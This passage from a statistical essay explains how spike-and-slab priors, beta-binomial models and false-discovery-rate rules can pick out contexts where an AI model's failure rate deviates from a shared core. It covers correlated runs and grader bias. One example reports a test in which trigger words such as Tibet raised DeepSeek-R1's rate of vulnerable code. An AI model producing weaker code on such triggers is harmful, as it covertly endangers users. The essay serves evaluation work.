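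The two figures for 1988 also differ. Eight people out of 82 is 10%, far below the median of 34% for q, because the paper counts people as core if the posterior median of their deviation is zero. If everyone in a sample had a deviation probability of 34%, every median would be zero and the whole sample would count as core, even though about a third of its members would be deviators. The number of contexts that pass a cutoff can therefore be a very bad estimate of the number of deviators. The sum of the deviation probabilities is a better estimate.

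The 1988 interval for q is wide because 20 noisy years of earnings are not enough to show who deviates. Even with only 82 people, the interval would be much narrower, roughly 6% to 17%, if all their labels were certain and eight were deviators. *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models* (2026) gives a related warning that reporting only a group's common value can mislead when it is uncertain whether a unit belongs to the group.

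The same data gave clear results for the other parameters. All 82 people in the 1988 sample shared the core autocorrelation, with a median q of 0.04 and an interval from 0.00 to 0.12. For the shock variances, the median q was 0.97 and nobody was in the core. So the method can detect sparse or dense heterogeneity when the data are informative enough. However, the autocorrelation result may partly reflect the prior. The prior for v gave the slab a standard deviation of roughly 0.36 to 0.66 around a core value of 0.97, and small individual differences are hard to detect with a slab that wide.

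Moon and colleagues also analyzed a broader sample that required only nine consecutive years of earnings. It covers about 500 to 1,100 people in most years, with more varied careers. In this sample, the median q was 0.99 for the level and return to experience and 0.89 for the autocorrelation, so almost everyone was a deviator.

Moon and colleagues had expected this difference. They note that researchers partly determine whether q is close to zero or one when they construct the sample. This choice would matter at least as much in an AI evaluation, where the evaluator writes the contexts. In a set of small variations on one coding task, most contexts might share a failure rate, with a few exceptions. If the evaluator added medical advice, translation and long agent tasks, the failure rates might differ so widely that no common value remained. An estimate of q describes the set of contexts tested,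 and we can infer little from it about the model's behaviour in general.

### Forecasts that favour the wrong model

Moon and colleagues also compared forecasts of each person's earnings one year ahead, using nine samples that ended between 1988 and 1996. The spike-and-slab model had a smaller squared error than the fully heterogeneous model in eight of the nine samples. The model in which everyone had the same level, return to experience and autocorrelation did about as well as the spike-and-slab model in five samples and slightly better in the other four.

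The homogeneous model also forecast better in the broader sample, with a typical error about 1.4% smaller, even though the estimates of q had indicated that nearly everyone deviated. A slightly wrong restriction can improve forecasts because it reduces noise in the estimates more than it adds bias.

This gives evaluators a reason not to choose a statistical model by its average predictive accuracy alone. When deviations are rare or mild, the contexts they want to find have little effect on the average. A homogeneous model could therefore have the best average accuracy even though it never flags a context.

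The individual forecasts were more encouraging. When Moon and colleagues used only a person's own earnings history, the 90% forecast intervals were about 40% wider than when they used the whole panel. Deviators benefited from the other people's data as much as core members did, although one might expect core members to benefit more. Moon and colleagues suggest that the uncertain labels may have blurred the difference.

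### Whether sparsity is real or assumed

The income panels don't establish how often real data have a large core and a few deviators. For regression, economists have argued about the corresponding question of whether only a few of many possible predictors matter.

Giannone and colleagues put a uniform prior on q and estimated it from six well-known data sets. Only one, on murder rates in American states, gave a posterior concentrated near zero. In that data set, the method selected squared income 65% of the time and almost never selected most of the other variables. For two data sets, the posterior favoured using all the predictors. For annual stock returns, the posterior for q hardly differed from the uniform prior.

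Giannone and colleagues used 130 indicators to forecast American industrial production. The best-fitting q was about 0.23, or roughly 30 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30. When they looked only at results with a very low q, some predictors stood out more clearly. They conclude that a researcher who insists on a low q would find a pattern that comes partly from the prior. An evaluator who fixes q at 2% because they expect deviators to be rare runs the same risk.

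Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, object that the normal slab can make data look dense. They added two predictors made of random numbers to five of the data sets. In the murder data, the method included these predictors less than 4% of the time, as it should. In the stock return data, which have only 68 annual observations, it included one of them 71% of the time and the other 48%.

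A narrow slab could explain this, because the data then barely change the prior odds. With q = 0.5 and v = 0.1, even a context exactly at the core value would have a deviation probability of 49%, although its estimated deviation would be practically zero. An evaluator who reports deviation probabilities should therefore report the estimated size of each deviation too.

Fava and Lopes also tried a slab with heavier tails. In data on court rulings about property, this reduced the number of predictors with an inclusion probability above one half from 106 to 30, out of 138. But in a simulation with fairly noisy data, the heavier-tailed slab missed a real predictor more often. They agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence, and dispute only whether this prior can measure sparsity reliably.

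Giannone and colleagues give two replies in their paper. First, in simulations, their method generally recovered the true share of nonzero coefficients, even when those coefficients were not normally distributed. However, when the predictors explained only 5% of the variation, it tended to put q near zero, which overstates sparsity. Second, limiting the model to a handful of predictors made its forecasts worse in every real data set except the murder data. This result is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how one interprets the inclusion probabilities.

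Sparsity also depends on how researchers define the variables. In *The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023), Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard re-examined three published studies that assumed only a few control variables mattered. Changes that should be harmless, such as choosing a different baseline category for a variable, moved some estimates by two standard errors or more. In a study of Black workers in the American South after the Second World War, such changes could lower the main estimate from 0.548 to 0.242 or raise it to 0.657. Their tests also tended to reject the assumption of sparsity in all three studies.

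Some of these problems should be milder for an AI evaluation. Economic predictors often overlap in the information they carry, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Contexts that are tested separately have their own runs, so one cannot act as a proxy for another. Each context is also compared with an estimated core value instead of an arbitrary baseline category. The main difficulty remains, because an evaluator usually has no theoretical reason to think that most contexts must share exactly one failure rate.

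Newer panel methods do not make that assumption. *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) lets each group lie at its own point between full homogeneity and full heterogeneity. *Empirical Bayes Estimation in Heterogeneous Coefficient Panel Models* (2026) estimates the distribution of the units' parameters from the data without fixing its shape in advance. An evaluator could use this second kind of estimate to check whether a spike-and-slab prior is suitable. A narrow peak with a few values far from it would support the prior, while a broad hump would count against it.

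An evaluator could adapt the idea of random predictors into a check that takes less work, by testing one ordinary context ten times, with fresh runs each time, and entering the results as ten separate contexts. All ten have the same true failure rate, so if that rate is the core rate, they should all get low deviation probabilities. If several don't, the slab is probably too narrow, the assumed noise is too small, or the data contain too little information to determine q.

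## Applying the prior to pass/fail test results

The normal version of the prior underestimates how often a core context will have several failures by chance, so an evaluator who applied it to pass/fail results would wrongly classify too many core contexts as deviators.

The remedy is to model the counts directly:

failures in context i ~ Binomial(n, p_i)

p_i = p0 with probability 1 − q

p_i ~ Beta(a, b) with probability q.

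The slab is now a beta distribution because failure rates must lie between 0 and 1. The number of failures in a deviating context then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is the binomial averaged over that beta distribution of failure rates.

### Six failures in fifty runs

Suppose the same 400 contexts have a core rate of 2%, a deviation share of 2% and a Beta(1,4) slab. If one context fails six times in 50 runs, the probability that it deviates depends on three numbers.

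The first is the binomial probability that a core context fails exactly six times. There are 15,890,700 ways to choose which six of the 50 runs fail, so the probability is

15,890,700 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁴⁴ = 0.00042.

The beta-binomial probability is the chance that a deviator fails exactly six times. For a Beta(1,4) slab and k failures in n runs, it simplifies to

4(n − k + 3)(n − k + 2)(n − k + 1) / ((n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)),

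which is 0.0513 here. A deviator is therefore about 123 times as likely as a core context to produce this result.

The prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 123 gives odds of 2.5 to 1, a deviation probability of 0.71.

| Failures in 50 runs | Chance for a core context | Chance for a deviator | Deviation probability | Estimated rate if it deviates | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
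| 0 | 36% | 7.4% | 0.004 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 6.6% | 0.007 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 5.8% | 0.08 | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 5.5% | 0.29 | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 0.042% | 5.1% | 0.71 | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 0.95 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 0.000005% | 3.9% | 0.9999 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

A context with four failures is probably core, while one with seven is almost certainly a deviator. Between those counts, each extra failure multiplies the odds that the context is a deviator by between five and seven. Partial pooling with a single normal prior estimated a failure rate of 5.7% for a context with four failures and 12.7% for one with ten. The spike-and-slab prior gives 2.5% and 20.0%, which pulls the unlucky core context almost back to the core rate and leaves the clear deviator at its own rate.

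Counting contexts gives the same answer. On average, a test of this kind will have 1.07 core contexts and 0.44 deviators with exactly five failures, so 29% of the contexts with that result are deviators. Evaluators decide separately how high the probability should be before they report a context.

This method would not detect a context that is safer than the core. About 8% of the Beta(1,4) slab covers failure rates below 2%, but more than a third of core contexts also pass every test, so a context that passes every test has a 0.4% probability of being a deviation.

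### How much the assumptions matter

The result for six failures sits in the uncertain middle of the table, so it shows how far the answer depends on the inputs.

| Assumption changed | Deviation probability at six failures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Deviation share of 1% | 0.55 |
| Deviation share of 5% | 0.87 |
| Uniform slab, Beta(1,1) | 0.49 |
| Core rate of 2.1% | 0.66 |
| Core rate of 2.36% | 0.52 |
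| Core rate of 3% | 0.26 |

The core rate needs the most care, because using the overall average of 2.36% would make the deviators harder to find. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) describes a similar problem, in which hospitals with unusual death rates can distort the estimated spread between hospitals that is used to decide which ones are unusual.

Estimating the core failure rate, p0, together with the labels avoids this. In each cycle of the Gibbs sampler, the evaluator draws p0 from a beta distribution. Its parameters are the number of failures plus one and the number of passes plus one, counted across the contexts currently labelled core. With about 19,600 core runs, the standard error of p0 is 0.1 percentage points. An error of that size moves the probability only from 0.71 to 0.66.

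The shape of the slab is harder to learn. Longjohn and colleagues estimate the two parameters of a beta distribution for accuracy across tasks, which amounts to the slab without a spike. There is no convenient formula for drawing those parameters, so their sampler needs an extra step. They give each parameter an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000. This would be a poor choice for a search with eight deviators, because a beta distribution with parameters in the thousands has a narrow peak, so the prior would favour slabs in which all deviators fail at nearly the same rate. With so few deviators, it is simpler to fix the slab and repeat the analysis with two or three other slabs.

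### A version with covariates

Some differences between contexts are predictable. Long agent tasks might fail more often than short questions, and the evaluator may want to find the contexts that are unusual even for their type. The model then works with log odds:

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = μ + β x_i + δ_i

δ_i = 0 with probability 1 − q

δ_i ~ Normal(m, s²) with probability q.

Here x_i describes the context, for instance 1 for an agent task and 0 otherwise, and δ_i is the deviation that x_i does not explain. A core failure rate of 2% corresponds to μ = −3.89. If β is 0.71, core agent tasks fail 4% of the time. A core agent task then has a 3.5% chance of exactly five failures in 50 runs, compared with 0.27% for other core contexts, so five failures on an agent task would no longer be remarkable.

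The beta-binomial formula does not apply to this version, so the evaluator has to average over δ_i numerically, which is quick for 400 contexts. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends models of this family for AI evaluation because each coefficient isolates one influence on the score, such as whether a human or a language model did the grading. Evaluators could also keep a single distribution for all the contexts and give it heavier tails, as *Addressing outliers in mixed-effects logistic regression* (2025) does with a t-distribution, but like the horseshoe, this would not give a deviation probability.

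### Small differences that nobody cares about

George and McCulloch observed that, with enough data, an analysis using an exact spike detects even trivial differences. A deployed model's logs might supply 50,000 runs per context.

At that size, a context with a true rate of 2.5% would show about 1,250 failures, compared with 1,000 at the core rate. The model above would give odds of roughly 900 million to 1 that it is a deviator. Any context with an observed rate above about 2.3% would have a deviation probability over one half. If ordinary contexts varied around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, more than a third of them would count as deviators, so the model would no longer produce a short list of exceptions.

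A narrow spike, which *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) calls "soft", avoids this. For failure rates, the spike is a tight beta distribution from which the core contexts' rates are drawn. Beta(20, 980), for example, has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points.

| Result | Deviation probability, exact spike | Deviation probability, Beta(20, 980) spike |
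|---|---|---|
| 4 failures in 50 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 5 failures in 50 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 6 failures in 50 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 7 failures in 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1,250 failures in 50,000 | over 0.999999 | 0.002 |

The wider spike does little harm in the small test and removes the false alarm in the large one. George and McCulloch's rule sets the spike's width so that the spike and slab densities cross at the smallest difference that matters, which here would be a failure rate of about 3.2%. But the rule doesn't account for the deviation share. When only one context in 50 deviates, a context's failure rate has to reach about 4% before its deviation probability passes one half, however many runs it has. An evaluator who cares about a rise to 3% therefore needs a narrower spike than the rule suggests.

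It may be easier to keep the exact spike and use the same posterior to compute the probability that the context's failure rate exceeds 3%. For the context with 1,250 failures in 50,000 runs, this probability is practically zero, because 3% is about seven standard errors above the observed rate. For a context with six failures in 50 runs, it is almost the same as the deviation probability, 0.71. The evaluator can then report contexts that probably fail more than 3% of the time and ignore the rest, without tuning the spike.

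### Runs that repeat each other

The binomial distribution assumes that runs are independent. But evaluators often write a few prompts for a context and run each one several times, and a model tends to handle the same prompt the same way each time.

A model often gets the same result each time it attempts the same coding problem. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each model five times per problem under each of two instructions. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, where 0 means the runs were independent and 1 means their results were identical.

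The design effect measures how much information this correlation removes. For m runs per prompt with correlation ρ, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and the effective number of runs is the actual number divided by it. If a context has ten prompts with five runs each and ρ is 0.74, the design effect is about 4, so the 50 runs carry as much information about that kind of prompt as 12 or 13 independent ones. The loss is greater when runs are nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 scenarios 30 times each at the setting that minimizes randomness. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made its standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

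When failures are rare, correlation between runs of the same prompt mainly increases the number of contexts with many failures. If runs were independent, 0.2 of the 392 core contexts would have six or more failures on average. With ten prompts, five runs each and a correlation of 0.74, about ten would, which is more than the number of real deviators. A single prompt that always fails is enough to give a core context five failures. If the evaluator allowed for the correlation, the deviation probability for a context with six failures would drop from 0.71 to roughly 0.1. The correlation of 0.74 comes from coding problems, many of which the models passed or failed consistently, and rare failures in another kind of test could be more or less correlated.

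The evaluator can measure the correlation and replace the binomial for core contexts with a distribution that accounts for it. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a usable estimate. It is better to run 50 different prompts once each, which avoids most of the problem. If the prompts are a random sample of the context, the number of failures is binomial even when every prompt either always fails or never does.

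The 50 prompts have to be really different from one another, though. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning in four sets of attacks on language models. They estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Accounting for the groups cut their prediction errors by 4% to 73%.

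Whether a flagged context is an error depends on what the evaluator means by a context. Zhou and colleagues note that the simple binomial interval is about half the correct width for conclusions about new problems, and about twice the correct width for conclusions about the 99 problems themselves. Similarly, if one of a context's ten prompts always fails, the context's true failure rate on those ten prompts is at least 10%, and calling it a deviator would be correct. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model behaves differently with that kind of user or request. Before reporting a context, an evaluator should check whether its failures come from several prompts or from one.

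### Graders that err more in one context

A measured failure rate also depends on how the responses are scored. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that changing the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In large tests the scorer is usually another language model, and its errors can make an ordinary context look like a deviator.

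Suppose an automated grader is perfect in 399 contexts, but in the last one, where users write in a language it handles poorly, it marks 10% of good responses as failures. The model's true failure rate there is 2%, as in the core. The grader will report

2% + 10% × 98% = 11.8%,

or about six failures in 50 runs, which gives a deviation probability of 0.71. More runs would make matters worse. With 500 runs the grader would report about 59 failures, and the model would be virtually certain of a deviation that is entirely the grader's doing.

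Grader accuracy seems to vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, found that automated graders agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but agreement was notably lower and less stable in Igbo. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that a small grader picked the better of two responses 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66% in Swahili, though the test used only ten source texts per language, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

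Uneven grading can produce false differences, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had scored the topics almost equally (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models from six providers was too generous to one topic and slightly too harsh on another, and a standard test on its scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). The problem was not apparent from the panel's size or from its agreement with the human raters, which was 0.66, a level conventionally called substantial.

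Arawjo then corrected the scores with prediction-powered inference. Humans score a random sample from each group, and the method uses those scores to estimate the grader's average error in that group and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the final result. With 30 human scores per topic, the false difference disappeared (p = 0.31). In 300 repetitions with different random samples, the corrected test found a difference only 5% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

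For pass/fail scores, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978. In terms of failures, it is

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f),

where f is the share of good responses that the grader marks as failures and t is the share of real failures that it catches. In the example, f is 10% and t is 100%, so the formula gives (11.8% − 10%) / 90% = 2%. The correction still works if failures are more common in the test than in the human-scored sample. It does require the grader to have the same f and t in both. A single f estimated across all 400 contexts would be close to zero, and the false deviator would survive.

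Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, f and t together, and keep f and t within ranges that the human scores support. Their analysis shows that at a failure rate of 2%, a small error in f biases the result 49 times as much as an equal error in t. Letting f and t differ between groups of responses reduced the squared error by up to about 30%. The groups in their experiments are levels of the grader's own confidence, but an evaluator could use contexts instead.

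The obstacle is the amount of human work. Arawjo advises at least 30 human scores per condition, which would mean 12,000 for 400 contexts. Even 30 per context would be too few when failures are rare. If f is 10% in some context, an estimate from 30 good responses has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, nearly three times the core failure rate. Repeated ratings from the automated grader are no substitute for human scores. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one language model carried the information of fewer than two independent ratings.

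When failures are rare, a check that takes less work is possible. In the running example, the grader would mark roughly 470 of the 20,000 responses as failures, and people could read all of them. If they remove the false failures from every context, both core and deviator, the model can use the remaining counts directly. This does not recover failures that the grader missed, so a context where it misses most failures could still look like a core context. Reading 30 of that context's passed responses would reveal the problem if it were severe. If the true failure rate is 20% and the grader catches one failure in ten, about five of the 30 would be failures.

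### What AI evaluators have used so far

Some work on language models uses spike-and-slab priors, but apparently none places them over the contexts of an evaluation. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), for example, combines a language model's judgement with a spike-and-slab prior to choose variables for a regression.

Bayesian methods for pass/fail results are fairly common, but they lack the shared core. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own posterior, based only on that question's runs unless the evaluator supplies earlier results. Under its uniform prior, a context with four failures in 50 runs would have an estimated rate of 9.6%, which would not be pulled toward the rates in other contexts. Llewellyn and colleagues let similar prompts share a rate, but give each group's rate its own uniform prior. The closest precedent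 for count data comes from household surveys. *Global Household Energy Model* (2019), which estimates how many people cook with which fuels, combines a beta-binomial distribution for ordinary surveys with a uniform one for outliers. It does this to keep outliers from distorting the overall trend, whereas an AI evaluator would want to find them.

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 is suitable for a first trial because it ran each of its 121 configurations of trigger words 250 times. The configuration for industrial control systems in Tibet produced 68 vulnerable programs (27.2%). With a core rate of 19%, a deviation share of 2% and the Beta(1,4) slab, its deviation probability is only 0.24. The probability rises to 0.63 if the deviation share is 10%, which may be more realistic because other trigger words also had effects. Both figures probably understate the evidence, because the binomial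 counts differences in difficulty between tasks as noise. Every configuration used the same 50 coding tasks, so these differences cancel out when configurations are compared. If the binomial standard error is twice as large as it should be, as Zhou and colleagues found for a fixed set of problems, the Tibet result is more than six standard errors above the core rate instead of three.

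## Turning probabilities into a list of flagged contexts

An evaluator with 400 deviation probabilities still has to decide which contexts to report. Castillo and Roquain compare three rules for doing this. Each rule starts from the core probability, which is one minus the deviation probability, and needs a target. Suppose the evaluator sets it at 10%.

### Local, tail and cumulative rules

The local rule flags a context if its own core probability, also called the local false discovery rate, is at most 10%. In the running example, a context with six failures in 50 runs has a core probability of 29% and one with seven has 5%, so the rule flags contexts with seven or more failures.

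The tail rule considers all the contexts with at least as many failures as the one in question. On average, 0.19 of the 392 core contexts and 4.92 of the eight deviators will have six or more failures. The tail rate at six failures is therefore

0.19 / (0.19 + 4.92) = 3.7%,

and the rule flags contexts with six. At five failures the tail rate is 19%, which is too high. Statisticians call the tail rate a q-value, but it has nothing to do with the deviation share q.

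The cumulative rule ranks the contexts by core probability, lowest first, and flags them in that order for as long as the average core probability of the flagged contexts stays within the target. Here is how it would work if the eight highest failure counts were 18, 12, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5.

| Failures in 50 runs | Core probability | Average down to this context |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
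| 12 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.286 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.710 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.710 | 0.221 |

The rule flags the first six contexts. With a target of 20%, it would flag only one of the two contexts with five failures. Their results are identical, so an evaluator should flag both or neither.

The local rule limits the risk of error in each flag, while the tail and cumulative rules limit the share of errors in the whole list. The context with six failures is on the cumulative list only because the contexts above it, which clearly deviate, keep the average risk of error low. The list should therefore also show each context's own probability.

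### Efron's two groups and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

These measures became popular in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) describes a model in which each gene is either null or non-null, and each group has its own distribution of measurements. A spike-and-slab prior is a version of this model in which every context in the null group has exactly the core value.

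Efron's main example compares 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 men with prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had measurements between 3.1 and 3.3 standard errors, where chance alone would produce about 2.7. So roughly 16% of the 17 were probably false leads, an estimate that requires no assumption about the shape of the slab. Efron flagged 51 genes using a 20% cutoff for the local rate, which he admits is subjective. He estimated that about 420 genes were non-null, but most of them had measurements that null genes could easily produce. A repeat of the study would have flagged about 50 genes, with little overlap with the first list.

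The best-known way to control false discoveries is the procedure Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It gives each context a p-value, which is the probability that a core context would have at least as many failures. For each possible cutoff in the number of failures, the procedure multiplies the p-value at the cutoff by 400 to get the number of false flags to expect if every context were core. It then divides this by the number of contexts that reached the cutoff, and picks the lowest cutoff at which the result is at most 10%. Efron points out that this is essentially the tail rule, with the tail rate estimated from the observed counts.

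In the running example, about 0.19 contexts would have six or more failures by chance, so the procedure flags contexts with at least six failures if there are two or more of them. It would lower the threshold to five only if at least 13 contexts had five or more failures, and we expect fewer than seven. So it will usually produce the same list as the tail rule, without needing a slab or a value for q.

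An evaluator who ran every context equally often and only wants a list therefore gains little from the spike-and-slab prior at this step. The prior does give a probability for each context, and it ranks contexts better when their numbers of runs differ. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, criticizes the usual practice of ranking by p-values and argues for giving the local rate the central role. For example, three failures in ten runs and 133 failures in 5,000 runs both have p-values between 0.0008 and 0.0009, but the deviation probability is 0.75 for the small context and only 0.06 for the large one. The large context's probability is lower because its observed failure rate of 2.7% is close to the core and unlike the rates of most deviators.

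In *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron agrees with Cai's suggestion to use the tail rate to choose the list and the local rate to grade how certain each entry is. This also seems the best default for AI evaluations.

### Whether joint estimation replaces a correction

A conventional test at the 5% level would flag every context with four or more failures, including about seven core contexts. Researchers usually deal with this by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold to seven failures. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI systems before deployment, applies a refinement of this correction to eight criteria. In simulations with pass/fail scores, Arawjo found that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure detected the best option 26% of the time, versus 21% for Bonferroni, with almost the same rate of false findings.

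Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES needs no such correction because it estimates all the parameters together in one model. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies when an evaluation can end early, adopts this idea. It uses a hierarchical model to combine its results and calls this "multiplicity-adjusted pooling".

The best-known argument that multilevel models usually need no correction for multiple comparisons is in Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. In one example, a programme for premature babies ran at eight sites. Separate intervals showed a significant effect at seven sites, and the Bonferroni correction widened the intervals and cut this to five. A multilevel model uses partial pooling, which makes it harder for a site to stand out by chance. Gelman and colleagues also doubt that real effects are ever exactly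 zero, and they worry more about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong than about rejecting a true null hypothesis.

*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) includes a simulation in which a hierarchical model could use the same threshold, a posterior probability of 0.985, whether a trial had one endpoint or ten.

But Gelman and colleagues concede that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model" and that methods based on the false discovery rate may suit genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. Searching for eight deviating contexts among 400 looks much more like the genetics problem than like a comparison of eight sites.

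The partial pooling model from the start of the running example uses a single normal prior, and its 95% interval excludes the overall average for any context with four or more failures. Flagging those contexts would put about seven core contexts and six deviators on the list. More than half the flags would be wrong, even though the model estimates all 400 rates jointly, because a single bell curve fits these contexts badly. A normal distribution on the log odds, as in HiBayES, would probably raise the number of failures needed for a flag, but the prior would still be a single bell curve.

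#### How a learned deviation share penalizes a long search

A spike-and-slab prior can provide a real correction, but only if the data determine q. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, explain how this works. A uniform prior on q gives every number of deviators the same probability and divides it equally among all the sets of contexts of that size. If k contexts already count as deviators, the prior odds against adding one particular further context are

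(N − k) / (k + 1) to 1.

The odds against a first deviator among 400 contexts are 400 to 1. If eight contexts clearly deviate, the odds against a ninth are 392 to 9, or about 44 to 1, and six failures in 50 runs would give that ninth context a 0.74 probability of deviating. If the evaluator had instead searched 4,000 contexts and found the same eight clear deviators, the odds against a ninth would be about 444 to 1, and the same six failures would give it a probability of 0.22.

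If q is fixed, a context's probability doesn't depend on how many contexts are searched. With q at 0.02, six failures give a probability of 0.71 whether the search covers 400 contexts or 40,000. If the larger search still contained only eight deviators, flagging every context with six or more failures would produce about 19 false flags and five correct ones. Fixing q at 0.5 is far worse, though it may look neutral. In the running example, it would give every context with three or more failures a probability above one half, including about 31 core contexts.

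Scott and Berger tested this with a regression that had ten real variables and a growing number of pure noise variables. When they fixed q at 0.5, the number of noise variables with an inclusion probability above one half rose from zero to ten as the total number of noise variables grew from one to 90. When they gave q a uniform prior, at most one noise variable exceeded that threshold. With the uniform prior, though, the inclusion probability of one moderately strong real variable fell from 91% to 34%.

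They also warn against replacing the prior on q with a single best estimate. That estimate can be exactly zero even when the data only slightly favour a model with no real variables. Every deviation probability is then zero as well, which is much more certainty than the data justify.

#### Correct on average over the prior

If the prior is right, contexts with a deviation probability of 0.9 will be deviators 90% of the time. This holds however many contexts the evaluator tested, and even if the evaluator picked out the most extreme ones, because the probability already takes all the data into account. Castillo and Roquain show that when the prior is right, both the local rule and the tail rule keep the false discovery rate within the target.

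The guarantee is an average over many imaginary evaluations whose failure rates come from the prior. A real evaluator tests one AI model, whose failure rates may not resemble draws from the assumed slab. Suppose that all eight deviators fail 4% of the time, but the evaluator keeps the Beta(1,4) slab and a fixed q of 0.02. A threshold of six failures would then produce an average of 0.19 false flags and 0.12 correct ones. Over many such tests, more than 60% of the flags would be wrong, compared with the 3.7% calculated under the assumed prior. Estimating q instead of fixing it would also give some protection against a wrong slab. So few contexts would have high failure counts that the estimate would usually fall close to zero, which would raise the threshold.

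Another option is to estimate the slab's shape from the data. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation and Testing for Sparse and Heteroscedastic Signals* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2021) divides the range of possible effects into a fine grid and estimates a weight for each point. The method also allows the amount of noise to differ between units. Eight deviators are too few for this, but it could work in an evaluation with thousands of contexts.

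### Guarantees that do not average over the prior

Castillo and Roquain also proved results for a fixed set of true values. They estimate q from the data and study the highest false discovery rate that any set of deviations can produce, assuming deviating contexts are rare.

For the tail rule with target t, they proved that the false discovery rate is at most

C × t × log(1/t)

once the number of units is large enough. C is a constant that doesn't depend on t or on the true values. If the rule flags nothing when the estimated q is very small, the bound improves to C × t. For deviators that are all large enough, the false discovery rate approaches t itself, and the share of missed deviators approaches zero. With eight deviators among 400 contexts, "large enough" means more than about 2.8 standard errors from the core.

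The local rule is stricter. Its false discovery rate approaches zero as the number of units, N, grows, whatever the target, so it ends up making fewer false discoveries than the evaluator was willing to accept. With a Cauchy slab, the bound on this rate shrinks in proportion to log log N / log N, a ratio that falls only from 0.30 for 400 units to 0.19 for a million. However, *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (2021) supports the local rule when the aim is to minimize the sum of the false discovery rate and the share of missed deviators.

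The theorems have several conditions:

- The measurements are independent and normal, with known noise and a known core value.
- The deviators become a vanishing share of all units as the number of units grows.
- The slab is symmetric, with a single peak and tails between those of the Laplace and Cauchy distributions. This excludes a normal slab.
- The estimate of q maximizes the marginal likelihood and cannot go below 1/N, which also prevents the collapse to zero that Scott and Berger describe.

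The proofs also don't determine the size of C, but Castillo and Roquain's simulations with 10,000 units suggest that it is close to one. The tail rule came close to its target when deviations were large and rare. It slightly exceeded the target when 10% of the units deviated, and it also exceeded the target for deviations of intermediate size, especially with a Laplace slab.

*Empirical Bayes cumulative ℓ-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences* (2021) finds that the cumulative rule's false discovery rate also approaches the target when deviations are large, although Castillo and Roquain's earlier analysis suggests that it does so slowly.

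None of these theorems covers failure counts with a beta slab. The closest work is *Empirical Bayes large-scale multiple testing for high-dimensional binary outcome data* (Ning, 2023), which studies pass/fail data with a uniform slab. Ning found that the local rule can be too conservative and proposed two recalibrated procedures that control the false discovery rate correctly. This suggests that a local rule with a wide slab is more likely to miss deviators than to flag many core contexts, at least if the runs are independent.

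The horseshoe prior now has comparable guarantees, although it gives no deviation probability. *Multiple testing with the horseshoe* (Banerjee, Castillo and Villers, 2026) proposes two replacements computed from the posterior. The s-value replaces the local rate, and flagging with it achieves the lowest possible sum of false discoveries and misses as the number of units grows. Flagging with the S-value keeps the false discovery rate at a chosen target. The paper proves both results for normal measurements. The horseshoe's main advantage is speed in large regressions, so an evaluator who tests contexts separately has little reason to switch.

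### Choosing the threshold from costs

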